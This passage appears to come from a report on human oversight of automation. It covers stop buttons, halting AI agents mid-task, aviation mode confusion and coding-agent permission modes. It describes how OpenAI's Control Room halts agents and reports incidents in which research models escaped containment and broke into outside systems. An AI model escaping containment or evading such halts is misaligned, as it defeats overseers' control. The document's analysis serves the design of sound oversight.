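In both cases the passenger can raise the alarm, but someone or something else chooses where to stop. In a driverless car, the software or a remote operator has to make that choice. A car can usually stop somewhere tolerable within seconds, so a stop button is more reasonable for its passengers than for passengers in a lift.

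### Halting an agent halfway through a job

A software agent can stop at a bad point in its task. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They argue that the value of an interruption depends partly on how the system handles actions that are in progress or recently finished. The system might abort at once, finish the current step, or roll back what it has done.

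Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each customer, it copies the record into the new database, deletes the old copy, and emails the customer a new account number. The user notices that the agent is putting phone numbers in the wrong field and presses stop. By then the agent has finished 4,000 customers and has copied customer 4,001's record but not yet deleted the original.

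If the agent aborts the step, customer 4,001 is left in both databases and may get two bills. If it finishes the step, every customer is in exactly one database, but the agent has deleted one more good record and sent one more email.

Rolling back means restoring the 4,000 deleted records and removing the new copies. The user can do this only if someone kept a backup. Rolling back would also erase any orders customers placed in the new database since the move, unless someone first copied those orders across. It requires thousands more changes, and the user might not want to entrust them to the agent that just garbled the phone numbers. An ordinary program that restores the backup would be safer.

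A rollback can't unsend the 4,000 emails. The user can only send a second email telling customers to keep using their old account numbers. This is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. Similarly, a refund compensates for a mistaken payment, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. Some actions, such as leaking a medical record, have no adequate compensation because nobody can make the record secret again.

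The right choice depends on why the user pressed stop. Someone who wants to restart their laptop would prefer the agent to finish the current customer's record, while someone who has seen corrupted data would not. Since the agent can't tell the reason from the button press, a sensible default is to start nothing new, put the current record back as it was, and wait. In this example, the agent would remove the new copy of record 4,001 and leave the original alone. The user could then decide what to do about the 4,000 records already copied.

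OpenAI describes a monitor for its long-running agents that can pause a session and alert the user. The user reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is the software equivalent of a category 2 stop, because everything the agent needs to resume is still in place.

Much of the damage in the example came from the order of the work. If the agent had copied all 10,000 records first, waited for the user to check them, and only then deleted the originals and sent the emails, the user could have stopped it during the copying and thrown the copies away. Designers can therefore make a stop much more useful by putting irreversible steps last.

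### How many actions escape a stop

Some actions will happen before any stop takes effect. If an agent acts at a steady rate, their number is

*N* = *r* × (*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>press</sub> + *t*<sub>halt</sub>)

where *r* is the number of actions per second, *t*<sub>notice</sub> is the time from the first wrong action until someone notices, *t*<sub>press</sub> is the time that person takes to decide and give the command, and *t*<sub>halt</sub> is the time the system takes to obey.

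OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, its user needs 60 seconds to notice a mistake and 10 more to press stop, and the halt takes the full 35 seconds. The agent then takes about 52 actions between the mistake and the halt, or 0.5 × (60 + 10 + 35). An instant halt would reduce this to 35. Keeping the 35-second halt but noticing the mistake after 10 seconds instead of 60 would reduce it to about 27.

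Noticing a problem and deciding to stop the system can take far longer than this. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

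The table shows the formula's results for this incident and two variations. The rate is again assumed to be one action every two seconds, since the purpose is to compare the delays.

| Case | Notice | Decide and press | Halt | Actions that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 15 min | 3 min | 2.5 h | About 5,040 |
| Working 35-second halt, ordered on acknowledgement | 15 min | 3 min | 35 s | About 560 |
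| Working 35-second halt, ordered after a 30-minute investigation | 15 min | 30 min | 35 s | About 1,370 |

The last row reflects a rule, reported by SecurityWeek, that OpenAI's staff must pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. In that case the halt accounts for little more than 1% of the total delay, so making it instant would barely help unless the company also shortened the investigation. The company could instead pause first and investigate afterwards, but this would cause more unnecessary pauses when most alerts are false.

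The time a halt takes matters more when many agents work at once. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's document, mentions a team of 10,000 agents that worked on a mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every two seconds, the team would take 175,000 actions in 35 seconds, the upper limit for stopping given in the article's title.

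The formula counts actions without measuring how much harm each one does. A single payment to the wrong account can do more harm than a thousand file searches. This is one reason ISO forbids designers from using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards.

### Enforcing the halt from outside

The simplest way to stop an agent is to type "stop" into its conversation. That works only if the agent reads the message and acts on it. An agent in the middle of a long command may not read the message until the command finishes. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so an agent might stop when told to and resume the task later.

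Nobody should rely on a model that is already breaking rules to shut itself down, and the shutdown program should be stored where the model cannot edit it. 日本時事新聞 reports that, in July 2026, an OpenAI model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

OpenAI's halt system, Control Room, can stop an agent without its cooperation. To decide on each step, an agent's program has to request output from the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the servers running the model check each job's permission when it makes a request. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated, and the servers then refuse its requests. This can take up to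 35 seconds because the servers temporarily store the results of earlier permission checks, a delay OpenAI is working to remove.

Because the check happens on these servers, it works even if the researcher who wrote the agent's program forgot to include a stop function. The system also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. OpenAI's *Control Room* confirms that model output stops if the system goes down, so an attacker or a misbehaving model gains nothing by disabling it.

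Refusing requests or cutting off the model does not by itself end a program the agent has already started, such as one that deletes files one by one. A complete stop would also have to end running programs and withdraw the agent's passwords and network access. In related advice, OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to enforce file and network limits independently, and to block actions when the system that reviews them is unavailable.

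Failing closed suits research jobs, where an outage mostly wastes time and money. It would be a bad rule for cars if it meant cutting power whenever the data link dropped, because one network failure could strand hundreds of them in traffic. A car that loses its link needs enough working equipment on board to reach the roadside by itself.

### What a stop needs

A stop control has to be available at all times. ISO requires this in every operating mode of a machine, and it warns about controls that someone can disconnect, because a worker may reach for a disconnected one that looks active. A phone app's button for making a car pull over has the same weakness, since it may look normal when the phone has no signal. The car therefore needs its own button that people can reach from every seat.

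The person who presses stop also needs confirmation. Tesla tells riders to pull the door lever if they are in imminent danger or if the car does not stop after they ask it to pull over. But a highway pull-over may take a while, and a rider who gets no response can't tell a slow stop from a failed one. They may then pull the lever and stop the car in a traffic lane when it was about to reach the shoulder. A user who stops an agent also needs to know what it finished, what it left half done, which programs are still running, and which actions nobody can reverse.

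The last two requirements, independence from the system being stopped and a safe final state, conflict because finding a safe state usually takes the software that may be at fault. A switch that only cuts the power works even when the software has failed, but it cannot steer a car to the kerb or restore a customer's record.

Designers can deal with this by providing two stops. An ordinary stop signals the system to reach a safe state. If the system does not begin to do so within a fixed time, an independent stop takes over, with a rougher result. For an agent, the independent stop could block the model and its network access, and a person would then have to repair the records. For a car, it could be a separate braking controller that stops the car in its lane. Tesla's guide describes no such system behind the Cybercab's door lever.

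## Modes and mode confusion

The Cybercab's door lever has different effects on city streets and highways because the car has modes. A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to an input and what it does without one. Modes let a few controls have many functions, but an overseer who loses track of which mode is active can't predict what a control will do.

### Mode error, mode confusion and ignorance

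*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) gives the example of a cordless phone that rings in its cradle. Lifting the phone answers the call, so an owner who then presses the answer button out of habit hangs up. Pressing the button is a mode error, which *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. The cause is mode confusion, a mismatch between the device's actual mode and the mode the user believes it is in. Here, the owner believes the call is still unanswered. Mode confusion can also do harm without any wrong action. For example, a pilot who wrongly expects the autopilot to level off may do nothing.

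Bredereke and Lankenau wanted a definition of mode confusion precise enough for software to check. They treat the machine as a black box because its user can't see inside it, and they describe it by the events a user could observe, such as a button press or a wheelchair starting to move. After any sequence of events *s*, there may be a set of events *X* that the machine can refuse to perform. They call the pair (*s*, *X*) a "failure", a technical term that does not imply a fault.

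A mode is a set of such pairs, which together describe how the machine may behave from now on. Two internal states count as different modes only if the difference matters for safety. In the robotic wheelchair that Bredereke and Lankenau studied, steering angles of 30 and 35 degrees belong to the same mode because they are equivalent for avoiding obstacles.

The user's beliefs about the machine can take the same form. Let *M* be the user's mental model and *R* the machine and its surroundings as the user perceives them, both reduced to what matters for safety. There is no mode confusion if

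traces(*R*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*R*) ⊆ failures(*M*)

where the traces are the sequences of events that can occur. In other words, the machine never does anything the user's model rules out, and never refuses to do anything the model says it must do.

Suppose a pilot believes that dialling a new altitude always makes the aircraft level off there. It usually does, but in one autopilot mode the aircraft keeps climbing. The real machine can therefore refuse the event "level off" after "dial altitude". The pilot's model doesn't contain this pair of event and refusal, so the second condition fails and mode confusion is possible.

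By this definition, ignorance that the user is aware of is not mode confusion. A pilot who knows they are unsure whether the aircraft will level off allows for both outcomes, so neither is a surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau identify three causes of mode confusion: wrong knowledge, faulty observation (including missing an indicator because of distraction), and wrongly dismissing something as irrelevant to safety. Inattention can therefore cause mode confusion, but a distracted pilot is not confused if nothing has changed in the meantime.

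One can tell faulty observation from wrong knowledge by asking whether perfect senses would have removed the mismatch. If so, a clearer display might help. If not, the user needs better training or a simpler machine.

Under this definition, someone who thinks that anything might happen is never confused, because no behaviour falls outside their model, but they could not oversee the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge a milder form of this problem. A user can in principle allow for every internal choice the machine might make, but there are soon too many possibilities to keep in mind.

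### How an autopilot changes mode

Pilots give an airliner's autopilot its targets by typing in a whole route, with altitudes and speeds along it, or by dialing a single heading, speed or altitude on a panel. They then press a button to choose the mode the autopilot will use to meet those targets. The table lists the main vertical modes, which govern climbing and descending. The surprises in the table come from Sarter and Woods's work on the Boeing 737-300 and, for level change, from a Boeing 757 captain's report in Rosenkrans (2008), *Autoflight Audit*.

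| Vertical mode | What the autopilot does | What can surprise the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Holds a chosen rate of climb or descent | It switches to level change if the airspeed leaves its target range |
| Level change | Climbs or descends to the dialled altitude | It ignores altitude limits along the way |
| Altitude hold | Keeps the aircraft level | It engages automatically at the target altitude, so the pilot must select a climb mode to climb again |
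| Vertical navigation | Follows the altitudes and speeds of the typed route | It does not begin the planned descent unless the pilot has also dialled a lower altitude |
| Approach | Follows radio beams down to the runway | Once it has captured the beams, pressing its button again does not cancel it |

The modes also differ in how they control speed. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot uses pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose, to hold the rate of descent, while the engines control the speed. In a level change descent, the engines idle and the autopilot uses pitch to control the speed, so the aircraft descends as steeply as it must to hold the selected speed.

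Pilots can check the active mode on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations usually just above the main flight display. On the display Rosenkrans describes, engaged modes appear in green, with armed modes, which will engage when some condition is met, in white below them. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and altitude. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports a NASA study that found 289 rules for changes between vertical modes in the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them.

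Many of these changes happen without a command from the pilot. The autopilot changes mode when it reaches a target or has to keep the aircraft within safe limits, and outside disturbances can also trigger a change. Rosenkrans quotes a 737 captain whose aircraft flew through another plane's wake in 2007. The jolt knocked the flight guidance out of the mode that followed the selected heading, and neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

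A pilot's own input can also change the mode as a side effect. Sarter and Woods give this explanation for the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the autopilot ignores altitude limits in the typed route. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to dial a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Doing so a little earlier would not have changed the mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain power.

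### Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. The pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 reports were about how vertical navigation calculated its path. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised had more reason to answer, so the percentages may be too high. The individual reports are more useful because they show which modes cause trouble.

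Sarter and Woods then tested 20 volunteers on a training simulator. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training for it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers set tasks and asked questions. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but unusual situations were much harder.

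Before take-off, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it didn't know why it mattered.

Near the end of the flight, the pilots had to say how they would leave approach mode if air traffic control told them to turn away. Three methods work: pressing the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, retuning a radio, or switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (which display steering guidance). Only three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Another seven suggested a method that works and at least one that doesn't. In a real emergency, a pilot who first tried a method that doesn't work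 would lose time while another aircraft approached.

The researchers also switched off the radio signal for the descent path. Its indicator disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice.

Experience helped with some errors. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience did not make pilots aware of all the gaps in their knowledge. One comment after the flight was "I never knew that I did not know this." In Bredereke and Lankenau's account, this lack of awareness separates mode confusion from harmless ignorance.

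The study shows that people can operate a system well every day without knowing how it will respond in an emergency. However, it asked participants about an aborted take-off rather than having them perform one. A pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move and hold them back, as two of the participants said they would.

### Whether displays and training have helped

Boeing's designers tried to make mode changes easier to see by briefly drawing a green box around each new mode. Pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes, according to Boeing research that Rosenkrans quotes. Rosenkrans also mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

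*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a larger experiment with 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes during a simulated flight and sometimes artificially changed a mode indication to see whether they noticed. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications, and they often missed automatic mode changes. This is reasonable most of the time, because speed and altitude keep an aircraft safe, but it means pilots tend to learn of a mode change from its effects.

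Getting pilots to look more often would only partly solve the problem. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that someone can look straight at an indication without understanding it.

Training has not closed the gap either. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working autopilot did something unexpected. In the easiest case, where an aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. Only 21% did so when vertical navigation missed the altitude limits on a descent. Flight experience and the source of a pilot's training made no significant difference. Some events may not have applied to the pilots' current aircraft, which would lower the scores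 but would not explain why thousands of extra flying hours helped so little.

One reason may be that pilots rarely learn why the automation behaves as it does. Mumaw found that courses for pilots new to computerised cockpits taught mainly how to use the modes and neglected why they exist and when to choose each one. Daily flying doesn't teach this well either, because the cockpit gives little feedback about the automation's state.

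Most automation surprises are harmless. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state. Less experienced pilots had more surprises, so experience may teach pilots to avoid awkward situations even if it doesn't teach them to explain the automation.

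Better interfaces seem to reduce mode confusion. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) notes that a handful of redesigns reduced or eliminated pilots' confusion and errors. Boeing, for example, presented a design with only seven modes and plain labels such as "CLIMB", according to Rosenkrans. But the interfaces in the newest airliners changed little, which Mumaw attributes to economics. A new interface can require extra training, make certification harder, and prevent pilots from switching freely between an airline's old and new aircraft. Mumaw therefore proposes adding a display to existing cockpits to show what the autopilot is doing and what it will do next.

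### Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found that crews usually discover they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected. At cruising altitude, they normally have time to recover, but three well-known accidents happened during approaches to land, when there was much less time.

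In 1992, an Air Inter A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots could set the A320's descent by angle or by vertical speed, and they entered either value in the same window. The usual reconstruction is that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered 33 while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where this meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended roughly four times as fast as intended.

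The accident report, which Rosenkrans quotes, attributes the descent to an unintentional command by a crew who believed a different vertical mode was active. The mode labels and the vertical speed indicator were both correct, but the number the pilots had just set looked almost the same in either mode. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speeds with four digits, so that -3300 could no longer be mistaken for -3.3. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew even if they never discovered their error.

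In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally triggered go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it. This crew knew which mode was active, but they did not disengage it and then switched on the autopilot.

The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. In this mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which was set to climb. The autopilot countered the push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, almost to its nose-up limit. When the crew abandoned the landing, the engines' power and the stabiliser pitched the nose up steeply. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

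If the crew had pressed the autopilot's disconnect button as soon as the column felt heavy, they would have ended the struggle before the stabiliser had moved so far. The cockpit had no alarm for the stabiliser moving against the crew's inputs. Airbus had offered airlines a modification that would let a hard push on the column disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. A larger mode label would probably not have saved them, since they could read the mode correctly.

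In 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected level change mode to descend faster, but the altitude set on the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are.

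The pilot believed the autothrottle would still maintain the selected speed of 137 knots, but the speed fell to just over 100 knots and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also found that the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, contributed to the accident.

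The mode display showed HOLD, but the label was useful only to a pilot who knew it meant the speed was uncontrolled. The airspeed indicator showed the problem even to a pilot who didn't know this. The crew could have corrected it by pushing the levers forward by hand, but they did so too late.

### The 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews had a switch that could stop the software that was pushing the nose down. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to make the new aircraft handle like the previous model. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS relied on a faulty sensor on the Lion Air flight.

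MCAS changed the effect of a familiar action. Pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser if a failed autopilot's trim system was moving it to push the nose down, but not if MCAS was moving it. The engineers could predict which would happen, but a pilot who didn't know which system was active could not. In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, the pilot's model required the stabiliser to stop, but the machine could refuse to stop it.

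The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and several instruments disagreed. The captain repeatedly countered MCAS with a thumb switch that moves the stabiliser. After 21 activations, he handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Barshi and colleagues note that MCAS worked only when the wing flaps were up. The captain had briefly lowered them again, and keeping them down would probably have saved the flight, but the crew had no way of knowing this.

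The cut-out switches on the console between the pilots would also have worked, because they disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The day before, a different crew had used them when the same aircraft had a similar fault, and had landed safely without knowing about MCAS. So a control can work even if the overseer can't identify the fault, as long as the symptoms suggest using it. On the fatal flight, the stabiliser moved in bursts, amid many alarms, which made the problem harder to recognise as a runaway stabiliser.

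Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the time of the Ethiopian crash, and Barshi and colleagues say that crew supposedly knew about it and how to disable it. The pilots used the cut-out switches, but they then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which is very hard to turn at high speed. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing about the hidden function was therefore necessary to diagnose the problem properly, but not enough to recover the aircraft.

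### Who has final authority

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a computer should ever overrule a pilot. In normal operation, a modern Airbus such as the A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed a safe angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, however hard the pilot moves the sidestick. On a Boeing 777, the controls become much heavier near such limits, but a pilot who pulls or turns hard enough can exceed them.

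The argument for Airbus's approach is that a frightened pilot can pull back on the sidestick as hard as possible without stalling. The argument for Boeing's is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and a pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to avoid hitting a mountain. Either approach can cause mode confusion. For example, an Airbus that loses certain sensors switches to a mode with fewer protections, so a pull that was safe a minute earlier can cause a stall.

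Some Airbus aircraft automatically apply full power when they get close to a stall, and accidents give mixed evidence on whether this is safer. It would probably have helped Asiana 214, whose Boeing autothrottle was in HOLD mode and did not add power. In the Nagoya accident, the same kind of protection added power when the stabiliser was already forcing the nose up, which made the pitch-up worse.

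The two companies also give pilots different feedback. When a Boeing's autothrottle changes the engine power, the thrust levers move, while on most Airbus aircraft they stay still. Sarter and Woods write that losing cues such as moving throttles makes it harder to follow what the automation is doing. This favours Boeing's levers, though Asiana's crew failed to react to levers sitting at idle beside them.

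On the 737 MAX, Boeing departed from its own principle for one function. Pilots kept final authority through the thumb switch and the cut-out switches, but the column, which they would naturally use first, no longer stopped the stabiliser. Pilots can make little use of final authority if they can't tell which controls still give it to them.

### Cars that share the driving

Bredereke and Lankenau's wheelchair, Rolland, has the same basic problem as a partly automated car. Either the person or the software drives, depending on the mode. If the rider pushes the joystick forward, the chair normally moves forward, but it must not do so near a wall. The chair can detect a wall behind it that the rider can't see, so if it doesn't reverse, the rider may think it is faulty.

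A partly automated car often has separate functions for keeping its distance from the car ahead and for staying in its lane. In some designs, turning the wheel to avoid a pothole switches off the steering function but leaves the speed control on. The car continues at the same speed, and on a straight road it may stay in its lane for several seconds, so a driver who thinks it is still steering may not notice the change until the next bend. Another driver may think they have taken over completely and expect the car to slow down when they lift their foot, but it holds its speed.

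The most dangerous confusion is about who must watch the road. Some driving modes require the driver to watch at all times, while others let the driver look away in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, until the car asks them to take over. One car may offer both. The two can feel identical for an hour, because the car steers and brakes by itself in each. But when something happens that the software can't handle, the car warns the driver and keeps driving for a while in the second mode, and may do neither in the first.

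These are different modes under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, even while the car behaves the same, because its possible future behaviour differs. Drivers therefore can't tell which mode is active from how smoothly the car drives. They need a clear signal when responsibility returns to them, preferably one they can notice while looking away from the dashboard, such as a sound or a seat vibration.

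Pilots had trouble with the 737-300's modes after formal training and, in most cases, hundreds of hours of practice. Car buyers may get a short demonstration from a salesperson, and someone who rents or borrows the car may get nothing. A car's modes therefore need to be much simpler than an airliner's. One sensible rule would be for any driver action that ends automatic steering to end automatic speed control too, with a sound to confirm it. This would cause some unnecessary interruptions, and the car would have to slow gently to avoid surprising traffic behind it, but the driver would have to distinguish only two states.

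### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents often have modes that determine what they may do without asking. In a plan-only mode, the agent can read files and propose changes but can't make them. In an ask-each-time mode, it waits for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. In a free-running mode, it does both without waiting. How often users choose this last mode matters a good deal for oversight, but choosing it without knowing is a separate danger.

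Suppose a user types "clean up the test folder". In the plan-only mode, the agent lists the files it would delete. In the ask-each-time mode, it requests permission to delete them. When running freely, it deletes them without asking. A user who believes the agent is only planning can lose files by typing a request meant to start a discussion. The reverse mistake is usually just annoying. For example, a user might leave the agent to work overnight and find in the morning that it has spent almost all night waiting for an answer.

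Like autopilots, agents can change modes without a command from the user. If approving a plan switches the agent into a mode that carries it out without further questions, a user who meant only to accept the plan also gives up the chance to approve later steps. Permissions can accumulate too. A user who clicked "always allow" for a command that deletes temporary files may have forgotten about it a week later. The screen still indicates that the agent asks before acting, even though it now runs this command without asking.

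In plan-only mode, the program around the model blocks any change the model tries to make. Users can mistake typing "don't change anything yet" for selecting this mode, but that instruction, like typing "stop", works only if the model follows it.

The remedies are easier to apply than in a cockpit because a screen has plenty of room and software is cheap to change. The program could show the active mode beside the input box, along with any standing permissions that weaken it. It could also require a separate choice before the agent moves from planning to acting. For a request like the one above, a line reading "this will delete files without asking" would be clearer than the name of a mode.

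### Whether start and stop abolish mode confusion

Removing every mode selector would prevent users from choosing the wrong mode. The accidents at Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco offer some support for doing this, because in each one the crew's own inputs put the automation into a mode whose effects they didn't anticipate. A passenger with only a start and a stop button couldn't have made any of those errors.

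MCAS, however, did not need to be selected by the pilots. It activated when the flaps were up and a sensor gave a false reading. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without immediate instructions, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Removing the mode selector changes none of these conditions, and simplifying the interface may make the feedback worse.

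A robotaxi stopped in traffic may be waiting for a light, or its software may be stuck and waiting for a remote operator. Both look the same from the back seat, but a car waiting for a light will leave within a minute, while a stuck one may not move until somebody helps. These are different modes by Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, which depends on what the machine can do next. A rider who assumes the car is waiting for a light may sit there for ten minutes before calling anyone.

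The stop button can also have hidden modes, since its effect may depend on the road a vehicle is on or the programs an agent has already started. Unless the designer has provided a more specific message, an agent's user sees "stopped" whether or not a program is still running.

A defender of the simple interface could reply that riders assume only that the car will do something sensible, so they won't be surprised whether it waits, pulls over or takes another road. The formal definition supports this reply, because a model that allows many outcomes is hard to contradict. But such a model avoids confusion only by predicting very little, and it leaves the rider with no idea when to press stop. That is acceptable for a passenger whom nobody relies on to notice a fault, but not for an overseer.

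Removing controls also removes ways to recover. The thumb switch let Lion Air's captain keep the aircraft flying through 21 activations of a function the captain had never heard of. With only a stop button, the captain would have depended on Boeing's engineers having foreseen this fault and decided what the button should do in mid-air.

A start-and-stop interface avoids mode confusion without lowering the overseer's expectations only if each button has the same safety-relevant effect in every internal state and the states don't call for different responses from the overseer. A desk fan meets this standard, but a robotaxi does not. The robotaxi's designers can get closer by displaying the differences that matter to the rider, such as "waiting for a traffic light", "waiting for remote help" or "looking for a safe place to stop". They don't need to display every internal state, and formal methods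 can help identify which ones they can safely leave out.

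## Working out the smallest correct interface

A designer can sometimes calculate whether an interface would still work without a particular button or display. This requires a list of the system's states, the events that move it between them, and the differences that matter to the overseer. A simpler calculation that counts only inputs and failures gives a rough idea of how few buttons might be enough.

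### Two buttons and five failures

The law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, limits what a controller with few inputs can do. An overseer with *k* distinguishable inputs can choose among at most *k* responses. If there are *r* kinds of failure, and no input has the same result for two of them, at least *r*/*k* different results will occur across the failures, however well the overseer chooses.

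For example, an email agent might read the wrong folder, write in the wrong language, address the wrong person, attach the wrong file, or answer a message it has already answered. Each failure needs its own correction, but the user has only two buttons, run and stop. The five failures will therefore lead to at least three different results (five divided by two, rounded up). If the only acceptable result is one correct email, the user can get it for at most two of the five failures. Doing nothing doesn't give the user a third option, because it has the same effect as pressing run on an agent that is already running.

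The bound no longer holds if one input has the same result for several failures. The stop button can do this because it keeps the email from being sent, whatever is wrong with it. A user who is content with no email can therefore handle all five failures with one button, just as a passenger whose pilot has collapsed needs only one button to land. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, moving at random either faster or slower. The law therefore sets a minimum number of buttons only once someone has decided which results are acceptable.

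Sequences of presses can express more than single presses. With two buttons, two presses give four combinations and three give eight, which is enough for five failures. But if each press takes a second, a car at 65 mph travels about 87 metres before the message is complete. Codes like this also create modes, since the effect of a press depends on the presses before it. A sentence typed in a text box can select among millions of responses, but it also takes time to write, and the agent may misread it.

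The overseer also has to know which failure has occurred. If all five failures turn on the same warning light, an overseer with five buttons can only guess which one to press.

### Merging states the user need not tell apart

Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani's *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007) describes how to find the least a user needs to know. The method starts with a state machine, which lists the system's states and the events that move it between them. The user's task divides these states into groups the user must be able to tell apart. A second state machine, called the user model, is usually smaller and represents the information the user gets from the display and the manual.

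The analyst runs the two machines side by side and looks for three faults:

- In an error state, the user model indicates one group of states while the system is in another.
- In a blocking state, the system can change in a way that the user model leaves out.
- In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the system cannot make.

Heymann and Degani applied this kind of analysis to an autopilot that sometimes keeps climbing, instead of levelling off, when the pilot dials a new altitude. Its response depends on details of the manoeuvre that the cockpit does not display, so an error state is possible if the pilot always expects it to level off. If the manual described the continued climb, the pilot would know that both outcomes are possible, but not which one to expect. To make the outcome predictable, the designers would have to display the missing information in the cockpit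 or make the autopilot respond the same way every time.

To find the smallest adequate user model, one merges states as far as possible without causing any of the three faults. Another of Heymann and Degani's examples, the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle, shows how this works. *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) describes the transmission as having three levels (low, medium and high) and eight internal states, one per gear, with three gears in low, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes level with a lever. Within a level, the transmission changes gear automatically, and the driver can hear the changes.

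Suppose the driver needs to know the current level and what the lever will do next. The merging then goes as follows:

1. Put the eight states into three groups, one for each level.
2. Pushing the lever up in the first or second low gear selects medium, but in the third low gear it selects high. The third low gear therefore needs a group of its own.
3. An automatic upshift takes the first low gear to the second, and the second to the third. A driver who cannot tell the first two apart will not know when the transmission has reached the third, so these need separate groups too.
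4. The gears within medium need no further splitting, and neither do those within high.

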